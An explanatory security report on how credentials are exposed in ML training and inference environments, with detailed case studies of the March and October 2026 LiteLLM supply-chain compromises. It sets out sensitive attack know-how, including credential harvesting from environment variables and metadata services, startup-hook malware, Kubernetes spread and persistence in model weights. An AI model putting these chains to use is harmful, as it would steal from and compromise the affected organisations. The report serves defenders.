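# Credential theft, persistence and altered outputs in machine-learning training and inference environments

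## Where ML environments keep credentials and what code inside them can reach

A machine-learning environment is the set of machines, software and accounts that people use to train, test or serve a model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data, and inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers. This work depends on services outside the machine, including data storage, a public hub for downloading models, a dashboard for results and often a paid model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. These services accept only requests that carry a credential, which is usually a string of characters that the software sends with the request. Anyone who has the string can use it to gain the same access.

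A long-lived credential is a key or token that works until someone revokes it, while a short-lived credential expires by itself, typically within minutes or hours. The difference matters because people are slow to revoke credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that over 64% of the credentials the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, down only slightly from nearly 70% a year earlier. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has an interest in the figure, and the figure is not specific to machine learning.

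### Why an imported library has the access of the training script

An operating system gives permissions to processes, or running programs. When an engineer starts a training script, the system creates a process under the engineer's user account and checks that account's permissions each time the process opens a file. Importing a library loads its code into the same process. Python does not isolate that code from the script, so the library can read the script's memory, open the engineer's files and make network connections just as the script can. The same is true of the library's own dependencies, many of them unknown to the engineer. A startup hook, a file that Python processes whenever the interpreter starts, can run code with this access even if the script never imports the library.

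Models can bring code too, although people tend to think of them as data. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines models that come with their own Python files, usually because standard libraries don't support their architecture. Once the user sets an option that allows these files to run, they run with the same privileges as any other Python process on the machine.

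Two common precautions give credentials only limited protection. Running the job as an ordinary user instead of an administrator protects the system's own files, but the keys belong to that ordinary user, so the job's code can still read them. A container, which gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, can keep hostile code away from the rest of the machine, but any code inside the container can still reach whatever the operator put there for the job, including keys.

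### The places where credentials sit

Many keys reach a job through an environment variable, a named value that the operating system hands to a process. Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* describes how a child process by default inherits a copy of its parent's environment. A key that an engineer sets for one training script therefore also goes to the script's data-loading workers and to any outside tool the script calls. Unrelated processes can sometimes read it as well. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)*, a kernel permission check decides who may read the environment with which a process started, and other programs of the same user ordinarily pass it. Later changes to the environment do not update that record, so a script that reads its key and then deletes the variable may leave the key readable.

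The variable disappears with the process. The key inside it keeps its own lifetime, which may be years.

OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* and *Manage API keys* from Weights & Biases (W&B), which makes a service for recording training experiments, both recommend keeping keys in environment variables rather than in source code. This is good advice for preventing someone from accidentally committing a key to a shared repository, but it doesn't protect the key from hostile code running in the process.

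Configuration files hold the same kinds of key on disk. Command-line tools often save a credential in one after a login, and a key set as an environment variable can also end up in a file. OpenAI's instructions for macOS and Linux have the user add the variable to a shell startup file, which leaves the key on disk in plain text. W&B advises against keeping keys in plain-text configuration files. Any process running under the account that owns such a file can usually read it, as can anyone who obtains a backup or a container image that includes the home directory. The file also remains after the job ends, so code that runs months later can still read the key.

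Cloud machines can avoid storing a key by using a cloud role, a set of permissions that the cloud provider grants to a machine or job through short-lived credentials. An administrator defines which actions the role allows and attaches it to a machine. Software on the machine then requests the role's credentials from the metadata service, an address reachable only from inside the machine. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* notes that Amazon's own programming libraries do this automatically, so the engineer may never notice.

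In a basic setup, any code that can reach the metadata service's address can request credentials from it, including a library deep in the training script's dependency tree. AWS warns that outsiders may be able to obtain the credentials through programs that fetch web addresses on behalf of others, such as HTTP proxies. The credentials give whatever access the role allows, which in ML work nearly always includes storage.

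The credentials rotate automatically, with new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. AWS advises applications that keep a copy to refresh it every hour or at least 15 minutes before expiry. The credentials also work from outside the machine, so a thief who copies a set can use it until it expires. A short lifetime limits that kind of theft but does little to stop a thief whose code is still running on the machine, because the code can request new credentials for as long as the role stays attached.

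Larger teams often run their jobs on Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across a cluster of machines in units called pods. Workloads identify themselves to the cluster with a credential called a service account token. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* (v1.34) explains that Kubernetes places a token in every pod by default, whether or not the workload needs it. Any container that mounts the volume with the token can read it. The token gives access to the cluster's API server, through which people and programs create, inspect and delete workloads. Depending on the permissions administrators have granted to the account, that access can range from almost nothing to the whole cluster.

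These tokens last one hour by default, and Kubernetes renews them while the pod is running. The minimum is ten minutes, according to Kubernetes's documentation for version 1.33, and an administrator can cap the maximum. Kubernetes keeps no central record of the short-lived tokens it has issued, so an operator can't revoke one individually. The operator has to delete the pod, or delete and re-create the service account, which invalidates all of that account's tokens. Even then, an outside service that checks only a token's signature and dates will keep accepting the token until it expires.

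The problem is worse in older clusters, because Kubernetes generated service account tokens with no expiry date before version 1.24. Since version 1.29, it marks those tokens as invalid by default after a year without use, but a thief can keep one valid by using it occasionally. Administrators can still create tokens without an expiry date by hand in current versions, and the automatic clean-up skips these if the administrator has set them up as the documentation advises.

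A service account token may also give access to services outside the cluster. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Kubernetes* describes how a workload can exchange one for a short-lived OpenAI access token, and its *Configuring workload identity federation for Google Cloud* describes the same exchange for identity tokens issued by Google's metadata service. In OpenAI's example, the access token lasts an hour, and the workload repeats the exchange to get the next one. This is safer than a stored key because there is no permanent string to copy, but code inside the workload can also make the exchange if it can read the identity token. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes a similar arrangement and warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier in the chain can still undermine it.

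Build systems also hold credentials. A release pipeline builds, signs and publishes software in a series of automated steps, some of which need credentials for the sites where the software appears. One example is the pipeline at LiteLLM, a company that makes an AI gateway (a server that holds the keys of several model providers and passes requests and answers between them and applications). LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held the publishing credentials as static environment variables. It also reports that a compromised security scanner, which ran as one of the steps, could read credentials that only the publishing step needed.

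A publishing credential lets its holder release software under the project's name, so its theft can affect everyone who installs the next version. It stays valid until the project revokes it. *User access tokens*, from Hugging Face, which runs the largest model hub discussed here, describes an alternative in which the build system proves its identity at the start of each run and receives a short-lived token.

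### What sets ML environments apart

Almost all of this also applies to other software. A web shop, for example, keeps keys in environment variables, and its payment library could steal them. An ML job differs in how much unfamiliar code it runs and how much that code can reach.

An ordinary training script imports a framework, a tokenizer, data-handling libraries, an experiment-tracking client, and all their dependencies. Model repositories can also contain custom code that might run when the model is loaded. Siddiq and colleagues ran security scanners over about 45,000 such repositories on five model-sharing platforms. That figure indicates how common the practice is and is not a count of malicious models. Hugging Face alone hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026, far too many for anyone to review by hand. Separately, files in pickle, Python's native format for saved objects,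 can run code when a program loads them.

Access to storage tends to be broad because datasets are large and jobs write big files back. In SageMaker, Amazon's managed service for training and serving models, a job reaches storage through an execution role, the cloud role that the user names when requesting the job. A training job needs permission to list, read and write there, according to AWS's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors*. AWS's ready-made policies go further, and one for SageMaker jobs lets a single role use storage, track experiments, publish model packages and invoke cloud functions. Convenience is enough to explain such broad permissions, because a job that lacks one it needs fails, possibly after hours of paid computing.

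Notebooks make separation even harder. A notebook is a document that lets a researcher run code piece by piece in one process, which may run for days. A token entered on Monday is still in memory on Wednesday, when the researcher loads a newly installed package into the same process. Notebooks also make it easy to type the token straight into the document, which people then save and share. Hugging Face's short example of loading a private model assigns the token to a variable in the code, although the same page recommends a separate token for each use so that the owner can revoke one without affecting the others.

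A stolen key for a paid model gives the thief immediate use of an expensive service, whereas with most stolen passwords the thief still has to find something valuable to exploit. Using stolen credentials to run or resell AI models at the victim's expense is called LLMjacking. OpenAI lists unexpected charges, an exhausted monthly quota and data loss among the possible results of a stolen key, and notes that spending alerts alone do not stop the traffic. According to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*, a new key that belongs to a user has full permissions unless its creator narrows them.

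These keys also don't necessarily expire, and keys without an end date remain ordinary at Anthropic, OpenAI and the French provider Mistral. Anthropic asks the creator of a key to choose a lifetime, with presets from 3 hours to 30 days, a custom duration, or "Never", and nobody can change the choice afterwards. An organization can set a maximum lifetime, which removes the "Never" option. OpenAI recommends an expiry date and lets administrators enforce one. Mistral leaves such limits off by default, and switching them on doesn't change existing keys, according to its *API key expiration policy*.

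### Theft, persistence and altered outputs

Hostile code in an ML environment can lead to three outcomes. The first is theft, in which the code copies a credential, or data or weights it can read, and sends the copy to someone who uses it elsewhere. This takes seconds, and the job can still finish normally.

Persistence is a foothold that survives the end of the job, process or login that created it. A stolen long-lived key also lets an attacker come back, but defenders can end that access by revoking the key, whereas they have to find a foothold and remove it.

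Altered outputs are answers that differ from what the operator's own model and code would have produced. Code running in the inference process can change answers before they reach the user, and it needs no credential to do so. Such a change causes no unusual login or unexpected charge, so to detect it the operator would have to compare answers or files with a version known to be good.

A foothold can sit in four places, and they differ mainly in what it takes to get rid of it.

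- **The machine.** Here the foothold is something on the disk, such as a startup hook or a tampered copy of a model. Siddiq and colleagues include the tampered copy among their threat scenarios: libraries keep downloaded models on disk, so a later load can run the changed version without any network traffic while the original on the hub stays clean. They present this as a possibility, not as a case they observed. Deleting the machine and its disks removes it.
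- **The software image.** An image is the template from which new containers or machines start. If the foothold is in there, every fresh machine has it from the first second, and replacing machines achieves nothing until someone rebuilds the image from clean parts.
- **The pipeline definition.** This is the file that tells the build system which steps to run. A hostile step in it puts the foothold into each new image, so a team can rebuild the image quite conscientiously and bring the problem back.
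- **The model itself.** A change to the weights, or to the code that comes with them, travels with every copy, including to other companies. Reinstalling the software around the model does not touch it. The owner needs an earlier copy known to be good, or has to train again.

Responders therefore have to work out which place is affected before they clean up. It also helps to have a fingerprint of each image and model file (a short value computed from its contents) that was recorded before the incident and stored where the job could not write.

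### An invented example: one fine-tuning job and its four credentials

In this invented example, a small company wants a model that answers customers' questions in the company's style. An engineer rents a GPU machine from AWS and writes a script that downloads an open model from Hugging Face, reads old customer conversations from a storage bucket and fine-tunes the model on them. During the run, the script sends sample answers to a paid OpenAI model for grading and records the results with W&B. At the end, it saves the new model to the bucket and uploads it to the company's private repository on Hugging Face.

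The engineer has not been reckless in setting up these credentials. The OpenAI key has the default full permissions and no expiry date. The Hugging Face token is a "write" token, because the script uploads a model, and it covers every repository the engineer can write to. The W&B key is personal, and the engineer also belongs to a university laboratory's W&B organization. The storage role allows listing, reading and writing in one bucket.

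| Credential | Where it sits | What it opens | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-provider key (OpenAI) | Environment variable | Paid models and the other functions of the API project, at the company's expense | Not until someone revokes it |
| Storage role (AWS) | Metadata service | Customer conversations and saved models in one bucket, to list, read and overwrite | Each set of credentials at a fixed time, typically within hours; software on the machine can get new ones while the role stays attached |
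| Model-hub token (Hugging Face) | Environment variable | Private models that the engineer can read, and every repository to which the engineer can write | Not until someone deletes, refreshes or revokes it |
| Experiment-tracking key (W&B) | Configuration file | Results and settings at the company and at the university laboratory | Not until someone deletes it |

If one of the script's many libraries receives a hostile update, the hostile code runs in the same process as the script, so it can read both environment variables, open the configuration file and request the role's credentials from the metadata service. The script needs all four to do its work, and nothing in the set-up distinguishes a request by the script from one by the library.

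The engineer deletes the machine the next morning. Any copied role credentials stop working when they expire, and no new ones are available. The other three credentials keep working. If the engineer learns of the theft, creating new keys will not be enough. W&B has no single action that replaces a key, and the old key stays valid until its owner deletes it. The university laboratory may not know that a company's training job put its results at risk. Anyone who finds the leaked hub token can invalidate it at once by reporting it to Hugging Face.

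Narrower credentials would have been available. Hugging Face offers fine-grained tokens for particular models, and W&B offers service-account keys that can be limited to one team. The library could still have taken either credential, but neither would have given access to the laboratory's results.

A thief with the hub token can also replace the model in the company's private repository, and every later job that downloads the model gets the changed version. The attack then persists in the model and may change the answers customers get, even though the original machine has been deleted and there is nothing left on it to find. The storage role allows much the same thing while the job is running. Code needs the role's permission only long enough to overwrite the saved model in the bucket, and the changed file stays there after the credentials expire.

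## The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

On March 24, 2026, a criminal group uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where Python users get most of their libraries. The malicious code copied credentials from the machines it ran on and sent them to the attackers. The group had obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner it had compromised five days earlier.

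BerriAI offers LiteLLM as open-source software in two forms: an AI gateway that many applications share, and a library that a program imports to reach many model providers in a single format. Either form needs a key for each paid provider it calls, so an attacker who inserts malicious code into LiteLLM can expect to find model keys on a large share of the machines that use it. Researchers at the software-security company Sonatype said in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that attackers in this position can take secrets for several services without breaking into any of them. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* puts the package's downloads at more than 95 million a month.

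### From the scanner to the publishing token

Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security, checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many teams run it automatically in their build systems, which also hold credentials. The first theft in the chain happened in late February. According to Trend Micro (2026), someone using the handle MegaGame10418 exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's own build system and stole an access token belonging to an automated account called aqua-bot. Aqua disclosed the incident on March 1 and began replacing its credentials.

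Aqua replaced the credentials over a few days instead of all at once, which may have let the attacker keep access. If a stolen token can read the place where a team stores its credentials, the thief can also read any new ones the team stores there before revoking that token. Aqua raised this possibility in a statement quoted by Help Net Security but did not claim to have proved that it happened.

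On March 19 at 17:43 UTC, the group TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to attack teams that ran Trivy through GitHub's build service. Users of that service often specify a version by its tag, a readable label for a particular state of the code. Anyone who controls the repository can move a tag to different code. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags on the component that runs Trivy, and all seven on the component that installs it, to malicious code. The group also published a malicious release of Trivy itself, version 0.69.4 (The Hacker News, 2026).

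LiteLLM's pipeline then ran the compromised scanner. Dholakia and Jaff name three contributing factors: the shared environment, the static publishing credentials in it, and an unpinned Trivy. Because Trivy was not fixed to one exact version, a compromised copy could arrive without anyone choosing it.

PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature issues short-lived publishing tokens to recognized build services. FutureSearch, an AI company whose engineer discovered the attack, claims in *LiteLLM Hack* that this feature would have prevented it. Using it would at least have left no permanent PyPI token in the environment for the scanner to read. But LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, which is not among the four platforms that PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists as supporting Trusted Publishers, so the maintainers would have had to move their publishing to another platform first.

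Published accounts disagree about how the malicious versions reached PyPI. CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company, wrote that the poisoned build produced and published them. BerriAI described a direct upload that bypassed its pipeline. When The Hacker News asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK replied that these were stages of one attack and that its evidence concerned how the attackers got the credential. A direct upload looks right, because FutureSearch found no matching release in LiteLLM's public code repository, BerriAI found no malicious code in the main branch, and the security advisory for the two versions describes a token that leaked through Trivy and was then used for the upload. As of August, BerriAI had not answered questions about which account its forensic work supports.

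There is good evidence that one group was behind the whole chain. Legit Security's *When Your Scanner Becomes the Weapon* reports that the malware in Trivy, KICS (a scanner from Checkmarx) and LiteLLM encrypted stolen data with the same public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt that data, so an imitator who copied the public key from the Trivy malware could not have read the files they stole.

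### Import versus every Python start

The two LiteLLM versions started their hostile code in different ways, which determined who lost credentials. The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC with the code in a file belonging to the gateway server. Python executes a library's file only when a program imports it, so a developer who had 1.82.7 but never loaded the server part did not trigger the code, according to FutureSearch. Version 1.82.8, uploaded thirteen minutes later, also contained a malicious server file and added a startup hook.

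When the Python interpreter starts, it looks in the folder of installed packages for files of a certain type. These startup hooks mostly tell it where else to find libraries, but they can also contain a line of code, which Python executes. With LiteLLM 1.82.8 installed, notebooks, test suites and even pip, the standard tool for installing packages, ran the malware before doing their own work.

A team could search its own source code for LiteLLM, find nothing and still have the malware running, because another package had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names agent frameworks and tools for coordinating several models among the packages that might install it this way. A list of what a machine actually installed on March 24 is therefore more useful to check than a list of what the team meant to use.

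Many Python users keep a separate set of libraries, called an environment, for each project, and a hook in one environment doesn't run in another. NHS England (2026) therefore warned that the code would run on every use of Python "within that environment". However, environments separate only libraries, so once the hook runs, it has the user's permissions and can read the user's files from every project.

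PyPI and FutureSearch both state that the malware ran on installation, but the hook may not have run until the next Python interpreter started, because the one performing the installation was already running when the hook was written to disk. Automated builds run one Python tool after another, so the delay there is usually only seconds, and anyone who installed 1.82.8 should assume that the malware ran.

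### What the malware did

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes a script that first gathered login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, Kubernetes configuration, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and environment variables. The script also requested the credentials of the machine's cloud role from the metadata service. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded that the script read the variables that usually hold OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Legit Security adds that the code immediately used the role's credentials to query AWS, so their expiry within hours was no obstacle.

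The malware encrypted the data it had collected and sent it out. Version 1.82.8 used an address that resembled LiteLLM's own, and 1.82.7 used one that resembled Checkmarx's, so someone skimming a network log could mistake either for legitimate traffic. Because of the encryption, even a company that had recorded all its outgoing traffic couldn't tell which keys were stolen. It has to assume that the thieves took everything the process could reach.

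The malware then tried to spread. If it found a Kubernetes service account token, it tried to read all the cluster's secrets and start a pod with full privileges on every node (machine) in the cluster. These requests would fail unless the account had broad permissions. If it did, one poisoned Python environment could give the attacker access to every machine, because each new pod could access its node's file system.

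The malware's third function was to persist. It tried to install a small program on the local machine and on any node it reached, as a background service that the operating system restarts after a reboot. According to Legit Security, the service contacted the attackers' server about every 50 minutes for instructions, so the attackers could send new code long after the original theft.

Removing LiteLLM therefore leaves the service in place, and deleting a malicious pod leaves behind whatever the pod wrote to the node. A local package cache may also hold the compromised version, which could then be reinstalled the next time the package is installed. Sonatype advised that rebuilding from a known clean state may be the safest course.

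These analyses describe theft and persistence but do not report any tampering with model answers, although code in a gateway server is well placed to alter them.

### How a bug exposed it

FutureSearch (2026) published a minute-by-minute record of the discovery. At 10:58 UTC, six minutes after the upload of LiteLLM version 1.82.8, a laptop at the company downloaded it without anyone there having asked for it. The code editor Cursor had started a helper program that gives an AI model access to outside tools, and this program depended on LiteLLM without a pinned version. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, the engineer recalls that his machine, with 48 GB of memory, slowed so much that a simple monitor of running programs took tens of seconds to open. By 11:09 he had forced it to restart.

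The malware had a bug. Its startup hook launched the payload as a separate Python process, but each new Python process triggered the hook again, so the number of processes grew exponentially until the machine froze. The engineer, whom Help Net Security names as Callum McMahon, took this for an ordinary crash. He investigated it, using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to help with the analysis, and found the hook.

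It is hard to say how long the theft would have gone on without this mistake. Version 1.82.7 had no startup hook, so it did not cause the same explosion of processes. It was released before 1.82.8 but came to light because somebody was already examining the later version. FutureSearch's disclosure named only 1.82.8 at first and added 1.82.7 in an update at 12:30 UTC.

At 13:03 UTC, FutureSearch noted that the owner's account had closed the public GitHub discussion warning about the compromise as "not planned" and that hundreds of automated accounts were flooding it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the owner's account. The researcher Rami McCarthy later found that 76% of the spam accounts were also part of the network that had disrupted earlier disclosures about Trivy.

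### Why the official Docker image escaped

Many companies run LiteLLM from a Docker image. BerriAI's official image contained neither malicious version. BerriAI says the image does not use the compromised PyPI packages and is built from a file that pins each dependency. The compromise also did not affect users of BerriAI's hosted service, people who installed from the source repository, or anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier.

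A team that built its own image during the attack and installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could have included the malware in that image.

Pinned dependencies only partly explain why the official Docker image escaped the March compromise. The attackers also apparently did not replace the image itself, though they might have been able to, because the environment that the scanner could read also held the credentials for publishing Docker images. Pinning would not have protected users from a replaced image. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October 2026, after the maintainers had rebuilt their release process, attackers served malicious LiteLLM packages on both PyPI and Docker.

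### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

Estimates of how long the malicious versions were available differ by more than a factor of three.

| Source | Time available |
|---|---|
| Dholakia and Jaff | About 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25 UTC |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| NHS England | 2 hours 59 minutes, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC |

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) also gives about three hours. These figures can't all describe the same interval. PyPI's account deserves the most weight because its staff received the reports and carried out the quarantine (a block on further downloads). They put the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine 1 hour 12 minutes after that. Counting from 10:39, the first report arrived at about 11:58 and the quarantine began at about 13:11.

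On that timeline, a quarantine at 11:25 would have come half an hour before anybody complained. The discoverer had restarted his laptop only 16 minutes before 11:25, and still had to find the malware and report it. So the short figure is probably wrong as a measure of the full exposure, though nobody has explained where it came from. The upper end is also uncertain, because if PyPI counted from the second upload, the quarantine came at about 13:24, slightly before the time in the NHS alert.

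The 40-minute figure is not a reliable guide to whether a machine is safe. BerriAI tells users to treat any unpinned installation up to 16:00 UTC that day as suspect, and it had worked with PyPI to delete the packages by then.

The download counts appear to differ for the same reason, since the downloads per minute are similar. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in its 46-minute window, or about 1,000 a minute. PyPI counted over 119,000 in its longer window, or just under 800 a minute.

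### Downloads are not victims

Downloads don't correspond one-to-one with infected machines or victims. An automated build may fetch the package on every run, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads, while an internal mirror can fetch it once and pass it to many computers. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 pip installations of version 1.82.8 as an environment in which the malware ran. That is a reasonable upper estimate for infections through pip, but it gives little indication of how many organizations were affected.

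LiteLLM is installed around 1,700 times in an average minute. From the download figures, PyPI estimates that 40–50% of these installations had no fixed version and so took the newest release. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, of which 2,054 (88%) would have allowed a malicious version. Most of these specified only a minimum version. Only 209 packages required one exact safe version.

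A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, so developers who had one from before the attack were protected. It didn't protect people who installed those developers' libraries, because installing a library usually selects dependencies that fit its published requirements, without using the author's lock file. FutureSearch counted only direct dependencies, so its count excludes packages that relied on LiteLLM through other packages.

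### The stolen archive

In August 2026, two companies described what appeared to be the stolen files. CloudSEK said that a collection of roughly 434,000 files pointed to possible exposure at more than 2,500 organizations. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) analyzed a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files and attributed 118,829 records of build-system runs to 2,488 corporate domains. The file counts are so similar that both companies almost certainly examined the same material. Hudson Rock's result therefore supports CloudSEK's reading of the files but isn't an independent sample of victims. Both companies sell threat intelligence, and Hudson Rock has added the archive to its commercial platform.

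CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the figure of 434,000 counts captured files and data transfers. One file corresponds roughly to one run of a job, and a busy pipeline can run many times a day, so one pipeline can account for many files. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* (2026) and a CloudSEK press release carried by the Valdosta Daily Times (2026) both reported the figure as the number of compromised pipelines.

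It is also hard to tell who owns a file. In one case, the programmer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the build belonged to a subsidiary, AdsWizz. CloudSEK gives its top rating only when an organization's own domain appears in the data, and withholds a result if its two checks disagree. Many other files contain passwords and keys that appear to work, but no company name. A lookup tool can't match these files to their owners, so finding no match is only weak evidence that a company's credentials weren't stolen.

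The archive also seems to contain more than LiteLLM's victims. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* discusses data from Cisco and the European Commission, both of which other accounts connect with Trivy. The count of 2,488 domains is best read as a rough size for the exposed part of the wider campaign, and nobody has published a count for LiteLLM alone.

### Confirmed breaches

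A confirmed breach requires evidence, from the organization or a competent investigator, that somebody got into the organization's systems, and few cases meet that standard.

| Organization | Likely way in | Confirmed | Claimed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | LiteLLM | The company says the malicious versions affected it and that it contained unauthorized activity | Theft of about 4 TB, including source code and contractors' personal data |
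| Checkmarx | Trivy | The company says intruders entered its GitHub repositories and published malicious files | |
| European Commission | Trivy | CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, assesses with high confidence that attackers took over an AWS account; about 91.7 GB of compressed data left it | Which of the exposed credentials they used |
| S&P Global | Unclear | | Theft of 250 GB, according to the ransomware group Vect |
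| Guesty | Unclear | | Theft of 700 GB, according to Vect |

Mercor is the clearest case of a company affected through LiteLLM itself. It recruits specialists who produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so the incident may have affected those AI developers' own projects. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected, but Mercor had no obvious way to know the number, so its statement is not evidence of scale. Fortune also described the alleged loss of customers' datasets as unconfirmed. Hudson Rock says the archive held Mercor's keys for Anthropic's models and for several internal services, and that Meta later paused a large contract.

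Hudson Rock infers from the keys in the archive how the intruders entered each company, and it qualifies nearly every step with "likely". The method is reasonable, but the presence of a company's cloud key among stolen files shows only that a thief could have used it. The claims on a ransomware group's website have a different weakness, since the group wants to frighten the victim into paying.

In its July 2 alert, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), the FBI warned that affiliated criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the first attack, and asked organizations to replace every credential the malware could have reached. Some had evidently not finished by August. TechRadar reported that the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested leaked keys and found that some still worked, although the organization concerned had insisted that it had replaced them.

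### Arrests in Australia

Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested two men in Western Australia on August 26. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* gives their ages as 21 and 23. Prosecutors charged the younger man with eight offenses, including supplying data for computer crimes and dealing with the proceeds of crime. The police did not name the men, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

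The Record reports that, according to an FBI official, the group's code had potentially compromised more than a thousand organizations worldwide, a figure that covers the whole campaign. The arrests don't make the stolen credentials safe, because other criminals may already have them. The FBI's July alert describes TeamPCP as working with other groups, and Hudson Rock and CloudSEK both somehow obtained the files.

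### The next package, three days later

On March 27, the same campaign compromised the Python library that Telnyx, a communications company, publishes on PyPI. The library isn't an ML package, but the attack was similar to the one on LiteLLM because the attackers again added credential-stealing code to an established library. Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a name that imitates a popular one, and users can avoid it by checking the spelling. That check would not have protected LiteLLM or Telnyx users, because the malicious code was in the genuine packages.

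This time, reports from trusted volunteers triggered an automatic quarantine on PyPI, without an administrator having to act. The malicious Telnyx versions still stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes, which by PyPI's figures was over an hour longer than LiteLLM's. The first report took longer to arrive, and the quarantine took longer to follow it. Automatic quarantine does little until someone notices the malware, which doesn't usually cause a symptom as obvious as a frozen laptop.

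Telnyx said that the attackers had compromised only the channel through which it distributed the library, not its platform or customer data. Even so, the attackers can use one compromised package to reach others. Malware on a developer's machine steals a publishing token, the attackers use the token to add malware to that developer's package, and the package then steals tokens from developers who install it. The FBI attributes two later programs, Mini Shai-Hulud and its variant Miasma, to TeamPCP. Both spread by themselves across PyPI and npm, the equivalent site for JavaScript.

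## The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, BerriAI's own release pipeline built, signed and published LiteLLM 1.107.0, a version that stole credentials from the machines it ran on. The company had rebuilt the pipeline after the March attack, and several of the new safeguards worked as designed. The attacker got past them by using a key that had leaked in May and never been revoked to reach an account that could switch the safeguards off.

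### The pipeline BerriAI had rebuilt

LiteLLM said at the end of March that its new pipeline used isolated environments instead of the single shared one and kept releases separate from other work. The aims of the redesign included limiting what each package could access and reducing the number of sensitive environment variables (LiteLLM, 2026).

According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases ran from a private repository and used PyPI's Trusted Publishers, so BerriAI no longer had to store a permanent publishing token. The team signed its Docker images and made its Docker tags immutable, so nobody could move an existing tag to different content. Only one account could publish, and it worked only from a particular laptop in the office.

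These measures address what went wrong in March. A compromised scanner in an isolated step can't read the publishing credential, and immutable tags prevent the attack used on Trivy's users. LiteLLM (2026) reports that BerriAI also hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway and started paying outside researchers who found flaws, with supply-chain problems in the top category.

The October attacker started somewhere else, in an experimental side project.

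### From a public file to the owner's account

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the maintainers' account of October 23. It begins on May 27, when someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool that let AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub. The team quickly noticed, overwrote the commit and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key.

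Overwriting a commit hides a key from people who browse the repository afterwards, but it does not remove copies that others have already made, and GitHub can continue to serve the old version to anyone who knows its identifier. Jensen and Wang link to the old version in their report. The team overlooked revoking the leaked key, which was the only step that would have made it harmless.

The key still worked on October 10, 136 days later. The attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform and took the GitHub token the platform used to submit its proposals. BerriAI had given the platform a token from GitHub's command-line tool that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organization and gave the owner's access to every repository. A service account with narrow permissions would have been enough for an agent that proposes changes.

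Two-factor authentication didn't help, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the person has passed the second check and doesn't ask whoever holds the token to pass it again. GitHub normally asks owners to reconfirm their identity before sensitive changes to an organization or repository, but according to Jensen and Wang, these tokens are exempt from that too.

The attacker then used the owner's access to collect more credentials. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that this happened between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC on the same day. The attacker added build instructions to temporary branches of two repositories, and the build service ran them with the secrets it held for those repositories. Those secrets included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. The redesign had aimed to reduce such secrets, but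 an ordinary build could still access personal tokens seven months later.

By the end of October 10 the attacker therefore seems to have held three people's identities. Eleven days passed before the malicious release.

### Why the first reports gave a different cause

Many articles from the first days explain the theft differently. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that BerriAI then believed the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. BerriAI suspected that a recently patched vulnerability had let the attacker in. It had also seen Claude Code include a user's GitHub token in a response in certain situations, and a gateway that logs responses would store that token.

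This was a reasonable guess, because BerriAI had dealt with a bug in March that could copy API keys from request headers into its logs. But Jensen and Wang state that some assumptions in the earlier updates proved wrong or incomplete, and they call their post the canonical one. Both versions are still online because the company kept the earlier text as a record of the investigation.

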